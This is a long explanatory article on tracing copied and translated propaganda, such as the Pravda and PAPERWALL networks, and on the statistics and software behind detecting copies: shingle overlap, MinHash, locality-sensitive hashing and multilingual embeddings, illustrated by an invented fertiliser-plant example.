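# Tracking recycled propaganda across languages and outlets

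## How propaganda is copied, translated and reposted, and what tracing it can show

Propaganda is communication that a government, party or other organisation spreads systematically to win an audience over to its political aims. It can be true, and much of it is accurate in its details. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examines Entorno Diario, a now-defunct news site for Latin American readers that DiResta links to the Pentagon. She checked 42 of its articles and found one major factual error, a mix-up between two criminal groups with similar names. But about 70 percent of the 553 articles she recovered from archives mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none appeared to show Chinese activity in the region in a good light. The site tried to persuade readers mainly through which stories its editors picked and how they framed them.

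An organisation that wants to reach readers in many countries has little reason to write every item from scratch. Its staff can translate a post from the messaging service Telegram, trim it, reword it, give it a new picture and publish it under another name. Here, an *outlet* is any website, channel or account that publishes to an audience under its own name. An *influence network* is a set of outlets or accounts that publish for the same political purpose under common direction, whether or not they admit the link. A *copy* is any version derived from an earlier item, whether a verbatim reprint, an edited reprint, a translation or a *rewrite*, which keeps the content and changes the wording. Tracing means working out which items are copies of which, and then what the copying implies about the outlets involved.

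### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publishes only copied material. Investigators have traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and it has no link to the Russian media outlets called Pravda. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) covers 193 sites. Most were portals for Russian and Ukrainian towns, the oldest dating from 2013. Another 41 appeared in 2022 for Russian-speaking readers in Ukraine, and five more began publishing in June 2023 for readers in western countries that support Ukraine.

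The process is almost entirely automated. Software collects material from Telegram channels and other accounts of Russian or pro-Russian figures, from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and from the websites of local institutions. It translates the material where necessary and publishes it around the clock. Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the five western-facing sites published 152,464 articles. The operators choose the sources for each audience. The French site, for instance, drew on French-language Telegram channels, one of which had only 474 subscribers.

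In the French version of a TASS article about a Middle East trip by Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, the translation software turned her surname into the word for "column". The two are spelled alike in Russian, so the error points to a Russian original and an unchecked translation. The sites also list their source at the foot of each article, so an item's immediate origin is easy to find.

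In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, written for the Finnish company CheckFirst, Nelly P. (2026) counted 15,046,455 articles published on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026. About 6.8 million date from 2025 and 5.2 million from the first ten months of 2026. The network added about 18,000 articles a day in the last month of the count, and 28,497 on its busiest day, 15 May 2025. The English-language hub holds 2.4 million. The sources the network republishes most are Telegram channels and Russian state media, especially TASS and RIA Novosti.

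Other counts differ. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, counts more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with CheckFirst, found 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what was counted as a separate site, so comparing the totals does not show whether the network grew or shrank.

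On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites carried a story about a phone call in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy supposedly told the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The posts cited a brief article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. Most versions were in French or English, and the rest were in nine other languages, including Greek and Portuguese. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. The Pravda network usually draws on Russian sources, but these posts cited a Belgian one, so an investigator who looked only for a Russian original would have missed the Radio Prima article.

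Few people visit the Pravda sites directly. The five western-facing ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, according to VIGINUM, though Pravda material also reaches readers second-hand, through chatbots and Wikipedia. The sites also give readers in the European Union (EU) access to content from Russian media under EU sanctions.

### Other networks and other ways of copying

On 7 February 2024 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *PAPERWALL* (2024). The report identifies 123 domains, nearly all of them websites posing as local news outlets, in 30 countries, and traces them to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen. As camouflage, the sites, with names such as eiffelpost.com and sevillatimes.com, copied articles word for word from real newspapers in the target country. One page on eiffelpost.com loaded its photograph directly from the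 servers of *Le Parisien*. The operators mixed these articles and many commercial press releases with verbatim reprints from Chinese state media and anonymous attacks on Beijing's critics, usually in English whatever the country. In December 2023 every active site carried the same attack on Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who says that the COVID-19 virus came from a Chinese government laboratory.

Citizen Lab judged the campaign's impact negligible. Most of the domains had too little traffic to appear in the database it used, and some of the busier ones averaged about 50 visitors a day. China's embassy in Washington objected to the word "disinformation". Newslaundry's *123 Chinese websites ‘posing as local news outlets’ in 30 countries* (2024), citing Reuters, reports that a spokesperson called it a double standard to apply that word to pro-China reports while treating anti-China ones as true.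 A definition by purpose avoids this dispute, because the sites have fake local identities and a hidden common operator whether or not their articles are true.

The pro-Western case came out earlier. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had promoted US interests in Central Asia and the Middle East under false identities, and gave researchers part of the data. *Unheard Voice* (Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory, 24 August 2022) describes a series of covert campaigns over almost five years. Twitter named the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta named the United States. Neither the companies nor the researchers named an organisation.

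The Central Asian part of that operation used several editing methods. Its sham news site Intergazeta copied Russian-language articles from the BBC and the independent outlet Meduza, sometimes without credit, and often made small changes to pass them off as its own. It also assembled Russian articles from sections of several English ones, translated so literally that they read as foreign. One piece appeared first in Ukrainian on Texty.org.ua and then in English. Nine days after the English version, Intergazeta published a Russian one with passages cut, rephrased and added. Other accounts in the group shared the same pictures under slightly different captions and left hours or days between posts, apparently to hide the coordination. Few people saw any of it, and the average tweet in the data received 0.49 likes.

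Some operators copy a whole publication's appearance. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, is known for imitating the websites of real newspapers and filling them with its own articles. *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, by the news-rating company NewsGuard, puts the rise in Russia's use of hijacked media brands against the West at 850 percent in a single year. A publisher can also copy its own content to another domain. Several European internet providers block rt.com, the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT, but its content remains available at swentr.site, which RT registered in March 2022.

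Language models have made it easier to disguise a copy. An operator can ask a model to reword someone else's article or give it a different slant, as on the AI-written CopyCop sites. The result may share almost no phrases with the original, in which case a program that looks for repeated wording will miss it.

### An invented example

The following sections use one invented example to show what each method can and cannot detect. The plant, the outlets and all the figures are fictional.

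A fertiliser plant in northern Spain closes. In its notice, the company attributes the closure to maintenance and puts the number of staff at 304. A Russian-language Telegram channel publishes a 150-word post on the closure, blaming sanctions and putting the number of workers at 340. The post's photograph shows people outside a factory gate, with the company's sign at the left edge. Three copies of the post follow, and a local newspaper reports on the closure independently.

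| Item | Outlet and time | Language | What happened to the text | What happened to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Telegram channel, Monday 09:10 | Russian | Original post | Original photograph |
| B | News portal, Monday 09:40 | Spanish | Machine translation of A, complete | Same photograph, recompressed |
| C | Second news site, Monday 15:00 | Spanish | Reprint of B with two paragraphs cut | Same photograph, smaller |
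| D | Regional news site, Tuesday 07:30 | French | Rewrite of C by a language model | Cropped to remove the sign; caption places it in France |
| E | Local newspaper, Monday 12:00 | Spanish | Independent report from the company's notice | Its own photograph of the same gate |

### Same claim, same text, same source, same operator

People comparing such items can easily confuse four questions: whether the items make the same claim, contain the same text, originate from the same source, or were published by the same operator. Answering each question takes more evidence than answering the one before.

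Two items make the same claim when they assert the same thing about the same event. Items A and E both report that the plant has closed, although neither writer had seen the other's work. Many reporters cover the same real events, so a shared claim is weak evidence of copying. A shared *narrative*, meaning an interpretation that recurs across many stories, is even weaker evidence. Many people believe that sanctions hurt only those who impose them, and write so without anyone directing them.

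Shared text is stronger evidence of copying, because two writers seldom produce the same run of twenty words by chance, and items B and C share several such runs. Evidence of copying across languages takes other forms. Item D shares hardly any wording with C, even after translation, but it gives the facts in the same order and repeats the wrong figure of 340. The main innocent cause of identical text is *syndication*, in which an outlet republishes an article under a licence or agreement, as when newspapers print news-agency copy. Roughly a third of the Entorno Diario articles that DiResta recovered came from Agence France-Presse, and any other customer of the agency might have printed them word for word.

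To show that two items have the same source, an investigator has to find the item both descend from and rule out other routes. Item D could derive from A, B or C. It lacks the two paragraphs that the editor of C removed, which fits descent from C, but the model might have dropped them anyway. Publication times help only if the earliest version survives. Articles attacking Beijing's critics routinely disappeared from the PAPERWALL sites some time after publication, and Radio Free Asia's *Examining fake news sites generating Chinese propaganda* later found that some of the sites had gone blank.

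Sites that share a source do not necessarily share an operator. Of the 123 PAPERWALL domains, 98 linked to Times Newswire, an anonymous press-release site from which they took much of their content. But the security company Mandiant had found Times Newswire feeding a separate Chinese influence operation, and Citizen Lab declined to attribute the newswire to PAPERWALL's operators. The PAPERWALL sites also copied articles verbatim from *Le Parisien*, a newspaper that had no role in running them.

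Evidence about who runs the sites therefore has to come largely from outside the articles. South Korea's National Cyber Security Center had named Haimai as the firm behind 18 of the PAPERWALL sites, apparently because Haimai advertised paid placements on them. Citizen Lab thought this insufficient because it had found at least three other companies selling placements on the same network. It was persuaded because the two earliest PAPERWALL domains carried the same Google AdSense account number as Haimai's own website. Site operators use that number to collect their advertising income, so an unrelated firm would have little reason to put Haimai's number on its pages.

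For the Pravda network too, investigators have better public evidence for who built and ran the sites than for who, if anyone, gave the orders. DFRLab and CheckFirst found the logo of TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, on archived pages of the network's early sites. TigerWeb's website also shared an AdSense code with fourteen news sites and, in 2015, an internet address with one of the portals. On 15 July 2025, the EU sanctioned nine people and six organisations over Russia's destabilising actions, according to *Russian hybrid threats* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The list in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) includes TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, on the ground that his company runs the network. The decision also holds him responsible for policies attributable to the Russian government, but the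 published statement of reasons does not set out the evidence for this further claim.

Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, sort evidence about operators into technical traces such as shared servers, behaviour such as synchronised posting, and context such as the political interests that the content serves. They note that it is hard to distinguish a campaign's originator from others who spread the same content. They also accept that an investigation may establish the country from which people worked without identifying their organisation, or the organisation without showing that it acted on government orders. DiResta reached a similarly partial answer when she found that General Dynamics Information Technology, a US defence contractor, was paying for Google advertisements for the successors of the earlier Pentagon sites. She notes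 that this alone does not prove editorial control or command.

Propaganda operations can have the same operator even if they share no text. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) describes three Russian operations, including Doppelganger, run by one contractor, the Social Design Agency. They use different tactics and channels, so a search for copied text might never connect them.

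### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Nobody can compare 18,000 articles a day with one another, so investigators use software to find possible matches. For translations and rewrites, they usually use an *embedding*, a list of often several hundred numbers that a trained model assigns to a text or image so that similar items get similar lists. A program then compares two lists by their *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It multiplies the lists together number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by both lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in exactly the same direction and score 1.

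To decide from the score whether one text is a copy, an investigator has to choose a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a match. Suppose that items A and D score 0.81 and items A and E score 0.79. With a threshold of 0.75, both pairs count as matches, so E, the independent newspaper report, is wrongly treated as a copy. A threshold of 0.80 classifies both pairs correctly, but it will miss copies elsewhere that a model has altered more heavily.

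Three measures describe how well a threshold works. *Recall* is the share of real matches that the program declares. *Precision* is the share of declared matches that are real. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unrelated pairs that the program wrongly declares matches. Precision can be low even when the false-alarm rate is low, because almost every pair in most collections is unrelated, and a small share of those pairs can outnumber the real matches.

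Take a million candidate pairs of articles, of which 1 in 10,000 is a real copy. That makes 100 real copies and 999,900 unrelated pairs. With a recall of 0.9 the program finds 90 of the copies. What happens to precision then depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Real matches found | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
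| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A program that is wrong about one unrelated pair in a hundred thus produces a list in which more than 99 of every 100 entries are mistakes. At an error rate of 0.01%, an analyst has 190 pairs to check by hand, a manageable day's work, and will confirm nearly half of them. Larger collections make the problem worse, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of articles. One day's 18,000 Pravda articles form about 162 million pairs, and if nearly all were unrelated, a rate of 0.01% would still produce about 16,000 false matches.

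For the same reason, a precision figure means little unless the reader knows what share of the tested pairs are real copies. Researchers often test a program on a set in which half the pairs are real copies. On such a set, a program with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 99%. On the million pairs above, the same program has a precision of 0.9%.

Investigators can make a flagged pair more likely to be a real copy by comparing only articles that, for example, appeared within three days of each other and mention the same people and places. If this raises the share of real copies from 1 in 10,000 pairs to 1 in 100, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a precision of about 48%, the same as cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would have given without the filter. In practice the gain is smaller, because the filter removes easy pairs, such as a football report and an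 article on grain prices, and keeps pairs that look alike, which produce false alarms more often. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the one for pairs like A and E, where two outlets covered the same event and neither copied the other.

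## Collecting articles and finding copies in one language

Investigators can only match articles that someone has saved. Operators delete and alter pages, and they publish faster than anyone could copy by hand, so the first step is to build a collection that keeps each article's text, address and dates. Software can then search it for articles that share wording. In the fertiliser example, this search would link C to B, the two Spanish versions, but miss the Russian original and the French rewrite.

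### Building the collection

The investigator first needs a list of seed outlets, usually ones that earlier reports have exposed. Technical traces can add to the list. DFRLab found that news-armenia.com and georgia-news.com, registered two days apart in July 2024, shared an internet address with two other Pravda sites. The address belongs to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites, so sharing it is weak evidence of a link, but the close dates and similar names also suggest one. That autumn the Pravda network moved to a single domain, news-pravda.com, with 63 subdomains. The old sites redirected visitors there, so anyone still watching them would have found the new ones.

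Searching the web for text from known articles can also reveal unknown outlets. Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, did this with 1,547 English-language RT articles from 2023. Their tool, the Information Laundromat, sends a headline, passage or web address to four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, and scores the results by how closely the text matches. They found about 400 domains with identical or nearly identical articles, including a site about grilling and sports whose world news came almost entirely from RT.

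Searches for copies work better with distinctive text than with common phrases. Schafer and colleagues included all 490 of RT's opinion pieces from that year because these are longer than news reports, have more distinctive headlines and carry an author's name. On the tool's page, *The Information Laundromat*, the developers give the example of "Xi Jinping", which returns many pages with a match score of 100%, few of them relevant. They urge users to check every match by hand.

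The next step is to download the articles. Many sites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages for search engines. Sites that run on the publishing software WordPress often have an interface that returns every post with its publication and modification times. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton, 2023) used this interface in March 2023 to copy Reliable Recent News and War on Fakes, two sites linked to Doppelganger, and obtained 3,447 articles in 14,053 language versions. For the Pravda sites, CheckFirst worked out how the pages request articles from their server and collected new ones every hour, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*. Nelly P. writes that CheckFirst later went back through every site's archive and recovered articles that the earlier collection had missed.

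Some web pages contain no article text until a browser runs their scripts. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gives the example of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content under other names. Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, does not run scripts, and DFRLab found no article text in the Glassbridge pages it checked there. To save such a site, an investigator has to load each page in a browser first. Keeping the original page files is also worthwhile, because investigators need them to correct any mistakes in later processing.

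Each article needs three timestamps: the one printed on the page, the time it was last modified, and the time it was crawled. The crawl time is the only one the outlet cannot set. Heppell and colleagues also used WordPress post numbers, which follow the order of creation, to expose false publication dates. All times should be in one time zone. Items A and B carry the times 09:10 and 09:40, but if the Russian channel used Moscow time and the Spanish portal used Madrid time, the gap in summer would be an hour and a half rather than 30 minutes.

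Software then has to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and links around it. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) used an open-source program called trafilatura, which had scored an F1 of 0.91 on a test of 500 documents. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Some *boilerplate* still gets through, which is text that an outlet repeats from page to page, like a subscription notice or login message. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) removed it by deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles of its collection. This rule had a large effect on the results, as described below.

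The last step is to identify each article's language, because word matching works only within a single language. Programs do this much less accurately on short texts. Lazzaroni and colleagues ran three programs, and for one of them, lingua, they cite an accuracy of about 99% on whole sentences but only 74% on single words. The programs also give different results for smaller languages. One labelled 6,612 articles as Eastern Mari, a language spoken in Russia, and another labelled 66,556. Two of the programs use different codes for Mandarin, so a filter for only one code can miss every Chinese article.

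### General archives and purpose-built ones

Researchers cannot crawl every newspaper for a single investigation, so they also use general archives. Infini-News, a searchable version of Common Crawl's news collection, contains 1.357 billion articles from about 103,000 domains, collected between August 2016 and April 2026. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted by the characters that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search. A typical search of the whole archive takes about 6 milliseconds.

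Lazzaroni and colleagues kept all duplicates, which most builders of text collections remove. An investigator can therefore enter a sentence from item C and see every outlet in the archive that printed it. The search is exact, so it misses a copy if even one word of the phrase was changed. Searching for several short, unusual phrases works better than searching for a single long one.

However, the archive has large gaps. The crawler finds articles through news feeds and sitemaps, so it misses outlets without them, along with anything behind a paywall. The monthly volume has dropped noticeably since mid-2023, when many publishers began blocking Common Crawl's software. The archive also lacks the most recent articles, because they are added some time after publication and Lazzaroni and colleagues promise only one update a year.

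Common Crawl's much larger general archive also misses most of the Pravda network's output. In November 2025, DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language hub in Common Crawl. CheckFirst's first count had found 257,800 articles on that hub by April 2025, so Common Crawl had at most about a sixth of them. A copy may therefore exist even if a search of a general archive doesn't find it.

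CheckFirst's Pravda collection covers the network's sites in great depth but contains nothing from other outlets. An investigator who saw the same paragraph on ten of those sites could not tell from the collection alone whether fifty ordinary newspapers had also printed it from a news agency. It is best to use a purpose-built collection like this one to find suspect texts and a general news archive to see who else published them.

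### Measuring how much text two articles share

Programs that look for copies cut each text into overlapping runs of words, called *shingles* or n-grams, because comparing whole articles character by character would fail at the first deleted sentence. With runs of five words, the sentence "The plant closed because sanctions cut off its gas" gives five shingles, from "The plant closed because sanctions" to "sanctions cut off its gas". A text of *n* words has *n* − 4 five-word shingles.

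The program then treats each article as a set of shingles and computes the *Jaccard similarity* of the two sets. This is the number of shingles that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical texts score 1 and texts with no shingle in common score 0.

Suppose item B has 150 words and 146 shingles, and the editor cut two paragraphs totaling 50 words, leaving C with 100 words and 96 shingles. If the editor cut the last two paragraphs, all 96 shingles also occur in B, and the similarity is 96/146, or 0.66. If the editor cut two separate paragraphs from the middle, each cut joins words that were apart in B and creates four new shingles. The texts then share only 88 of their 154 distinct shingles, and the similarity is 88/154, or 0.57. With a threshold of 0.6, the program finds only the first version of C, although both versions omit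 the same amount of text.

*Containment*, the share of the shorter text's shingles that also occur in the longer one, avoids this problem. It is 96/96 in the first case and 88/96, or 0.92, in the second. It is also the better measure when an outlet pastes a few paragraphs of propaganda into a long article of its own. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that checks whether a text appears in part or in full in a large web collection.

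Very short texts are harder to match. A 20-word social media post has 16 shingles, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the similarity falls to 11/21, or 0.52. In *Unmasking information manipulation* (2023), Richard, Giordani and colleagues at VIGINUM measure the distance between social media messages separately in spelling, meaning and language, which lets them distinguish copied messages from reworded and translated ones.

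### Finding likely copies among billions of pairs

A collection of 200,000 articles contains almost 20 billion pairs. Computing the shingle overlap for every pair would take far too long, so programs use two shortcuts.

The first, *MinHash*, replaces each article's set of shingles with a short list of numbers. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) credits it to a 1997 paper by Andrei Broder. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program applies one to every shingle in the article and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with, say, 64 different hash functions, so every article, long or short, gets a *signature* of 64 numbers.

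Two articles have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. For example, 154 shingles occur in B or the second version of C, and 88 of them occur in both. The hash function in effect shuffles the 154 into a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. If the first one is shared, both articles have the same minimum; otherwise, the minima differ. The chance of agreement is therefore 88/154, which is the Jaccard similarity. The share of the 64 positions on which two signatures agree estimates this similarity, with a typical error of about 0.06 either way when the true similarity is 0.6.

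The second shortcut, *locality-sensitive hashing*, avoids comparing most signatures at all. The program divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and sorts the articles into groups that have exactly the same numbers in a band. Two articles become a candidate pair if they land in the same group for at least one band. If their similarity is *s*, the probability follows in four steps:

1. All *r* numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r.
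2. The band differs somewhere with probability 1 − s^r.
3. Every one of the *b* bands differs with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band agrees, so that the pair becomes a candidate, with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

If 64 numbers are split into 16 bands of four, two articles with a similarity of 0.6 agree on any one band with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. All 16 bands differ with probability 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.11, so the pair has an 89% chance of becoming a candidate. The table compares this with 14 bands of eight, which both *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) and *From Zero to Hero* (2026) use to remove duplicates from language model training text.

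| Similarity of the pair | Candidate with 16 bands of 4 | Candidate with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.02% (about 1 in 5,000) | about 1 in 400 million |
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 21% |
| 0.81 | 99.99% | 94% |

Longer bands produce fewer false candidates but miss most pairs with a similarity around 0.6, where many trimmed reprints lie. They work well for removing near-identical text from a training collection. They are less suitable for investigators, for whom false candidates are a minor problem because the program checks every candidate pair against the full signatures and discards those below the threshold. Most unrelated articles share no five-word run, but even if all 20 billion pairs had a similarity of 0.06, the shorter bands would produce only about 4 million candidates.

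### What the matches turn out to be

Metales and colleagues used this method to measure copying in ordinary news. They randomly sampled 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets in Common Crawl's news collection for 2017 to 2019. Their program compared the first 2,000 characters of each article using five-word shingles, 64-number signatures and a similarity threshold of 0.6. It matched 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, so the matches for many copies were missing.

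They then labelled 150 of the matched pairs by the reason for the match:

| Reason for the match | Pairs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Wire copy: both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Same owner: titles of one media group shared an article | 40 |
| Other syndication, such as licensed columns or public-radio material | 22 |
| Press release or statement that both outlets reproduced | 8 |
| Aggregator that republished another outlet's article | 1 |
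| Error: different stories with shared boilerplate | 27 |

Of the 150 matches, 123 (82%) were real copies. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers then labelled 70 matches and 30 control pairs without seeing its answers. They agreed on all 100 pairs about whether one report depended on the other, but differed on the exact label for 16. The researchers were checking their own program, which is a reason for some caution, but the matches came from a natural collection rather than a test set stocked with known copies.

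All 27 errors among the 150 matched pairs came from boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. After the researchers deleted the lines that occurred in at least 20 articles, 119 of the pairs still matched, and 116 of those were real copies. The deletion raised precision from 0.82 to 0.97 but lost seven real matches.

To measure recall, they edited 200 articles as newspapers edit agency copy, removing the place line, the agency's credit, the first line and the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these reprints to their originals, with a median similarity of 0.81. Cutting 30% of a text should by itself lower the similarity to about 0.7. The median was probably higher because the program compares only the first 2,000 characters, and much of the cut in longer articles falls after that point. Deleting paragraphs near the top would lower the similarity more. The program found none of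 the versions that language models had reworded.

Human journalists also reword, so the method undercounts ordinary copying too. *Rewrite the News* (2026) found reused sentences in 52% of 1,037 articles from the news agency STA, most of them paraphrased. For *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020) gathered everything that French news media published online in 2013. The working-paper version reports that only 33% of the content was original and that other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes. Copying within minutes is therefore normal in news.

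The usual amount of duplication varies between collections. The recipe in *From Zero to Hero* removed 22.4% of a collection of Armenian web documents as duplicates, but only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. An investigator who finds a lot of shared text among a group of Armenian sites therefore needs to know how much text other Armenian sites share before calling it unusual. These percentages include duplicates within a single outlet, so they are not comparable with the 18.9% above.

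### Separating innocent copies from suspicious ones

Almost all the real matches in the labelled sample had an ordinary explanation. An investigator who assumed that outlets publishing identical texts formed a network would mostly find customers of Reuters and the Associated Press (AP).

*An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (Horne and Adalı, 2018) describes other innocent causes of identical articles. It compares more than 54,000 articles published between April and July 2017 by 92 mostly American outlets. True Pundit, for example, copied over 160 articles from The Daily Caller, whose foundation offers articles free to any eligible publisher with a large audience. A reader who missed the credit at the foot of each article could mistake this for coordination. Many other identical articles came from authors who wrote for several outlets. Copying without credit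 was less common, but Horne and Adalı found several cases, including Infowars and Veterans Today reprinting articles from RT. The headlines of 58% of the copied articles differed from the originals, so a program that compares only headlines would miss many copies.

An investigator can check most of these explanations directly. Agency copy usually carries a credit, ownership registers show which titles belong to the same group, and a search for a few sentences will often turn up the press release. If hundreds of unrelated newspapers in a general archive carry the same paragraph, it probably came from an agency. If only B and C carry it, and neither credits anyone, the match deserves a closer look. This second inference is weaker than the first because the archives have gaps and may be missing other copies.

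Same-owner sharing needs particular care as a category, because covert networks do it too. The PAPERWALL sites all printed the same attack on Li-Meng Yan, and a program could not distinguish this from a regional newspaper group running one editorial in all its titles. The difference is that the newspaper group discloses who owns it. Copying does not reveal motive either. Schafer and colleagues could not tell whether the sites that reprinted RT did so out of conviction or for advertising income, or whether RT knew.

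### Chains of matches are clusters

Programs usually join matching pairs into groups. If B matches C and C matches another reprint, all three go into one group, even if B and that reprint are not similar enough to match directly. Metales and colleagues call these groups *chains*. They found 12,243, of which 7,550 contained two outlets and 165 contained 11 to 50.

Joining pairs in this way could combine articles that have little in common, but this rarely happened. After the researchers applied the 0.6 threshold strictly, 5% of the chains with three or more articles contained a pair below it, and none contained a pair below 0.3. In those chains, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one.

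The earliest article in such a chain may not be the source of the others, because the similarity of two texts doesn't show which one copied the other, and the real source may not be in the collection. Metales and colleagues describe two outlets that each summarise the same press release and a third that copies one of them. The program puts all three in one chain, though the first two never saw each other's work. The earliest article in a chain was often on the site of a newspaper that bought the story from AP or the Canadian Press, because the agency's own version was missing from the sample.

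Horne and Adalı ran into the same problem when they drew an arrow from each copy to the earlier article. When several outlets reprinted an AP story, the arrows pointed to AP and also to every customer that had published it before another did. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, looked like a major source for the mainstream press because it had published the full text of Donald Trump's speeches almost a day before the newspapers did. The newspapers had almost certainly not copied it, since the speeches were public.

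## Matching an article with its translations

Shingle matching cannot link item B of the fertiliser example to the Russian post it translates, because texts in different languages share no runs of words.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) show in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* how badly comparing shared phrases can mislead when channels publish in different languages. They took the 100 most frequent three-word phrases from each of six Telegram channels and computed the Jaccard similarity between channels. In posts on the war in Ukraine, two English-language channels, IntelSlava and DDGeopolitics, scored 0.12 with each other. Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel that publishes in Russian, averaged about 0.003 with the others. They call this a structural zero because the difference in language produces it regardless of the posts' content.

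They also compared the channels with multilingual embeddings. Rybar again had the lowest similarity, scoring 0.14 to 0.18 with the English-language channels, while most other pairs of channels scored between 0.20 and 0.30. These figures are averages over all pairs of sampled messages from two channels. Nearly all such pairs are unrelated, so a few translated posts would hardly change the average, and a low score does not mean that embeddings miss translations. An investigator looking for copies needs the highest-scoring individual pairs.

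### Translating everything or comparing directly

An investigator can translate every article into one language, usually English, and compare the translations. Alternatively, they can use a multilingual *encoder*, a model that turns text in any language it supports into an embedding, so that a program can compare a Russian article with a Spanish one directly.

Translation takes more computing than encoding because the translation model has to generate each article word by word, whereas an encoder reads the article once and returns a list of numbers. The difference is large with 15 million Pravda articles and many more from other outlets to compare them with. But translation gives the investigator texts that colleagues can read and that any English-language program can process. Shingle matching is still unreliable on the translations, because two translations of the same sentence often differ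 in wording.

Teams used both methods in a competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), to find the fact-checked claim that matched a social media post, sometimes in another language. In the cross-language part, each system searched 272,447 claims and could return ten. A team that used a multilingual encoder on the original texts found a correct claim for 82.5% of posts, and a team that translated everything into English found one for 81.0%. Both scored 93.8% when post and claim were in the same language.

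Both of these teams had *fine-tuned* their encoders, meaning they had trained existing models further on examples of the task. Without fine-tuning, translation worked better. The organisers' English-only encoder scored 70.5% on translated texts, while a multilingual one, E5-Large, scored 63.7% on the originals. *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) combined several encoders without fine-tuning and used English translations because multilingual models had done worse on the originals in its first experiments. Most of the cross-language pairs had English on one side and none involved Russian, so the results are a weak guide to Russian and Spanish.

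Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, tested encoders on German and French, a language pair without English. They had GPT-4 write four decoys for each translated news sentence, with similar wording but a different meaning. For a sentence about the Left Party adopting its programme for the European elections, one decoy described the party refusing the programme. The encoder had to rank the true translation above all four decoys. A random guess would succeed 20% of the time.

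| Encoder | Correct, comparing directly | Correct, after translating both sides into English |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Multilingual MPNet | 91.6% | 88.7% |
| Multilingual E5, large | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Multilingual GTE | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Multilingual E5, base | 87.1% | 90.8% |

In 279 cases LaBSE succeeded without translation but failed with it. Usually the translation model had replaced a specific German or French term with a broader English word, which blurred the difference between the true sentence and a decoy. Less often it had left out details or invented them. The translation model dates from 2021, so a current one would probably do better.

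These results support comparing articles directly when searching a large collection, provided the encoder suits the task, and then translating the few hundred pairs the search finds. Translating that many pairs requires little computation and lets a reader or a program check what each version says.

### How an encoder learns to ignore the language

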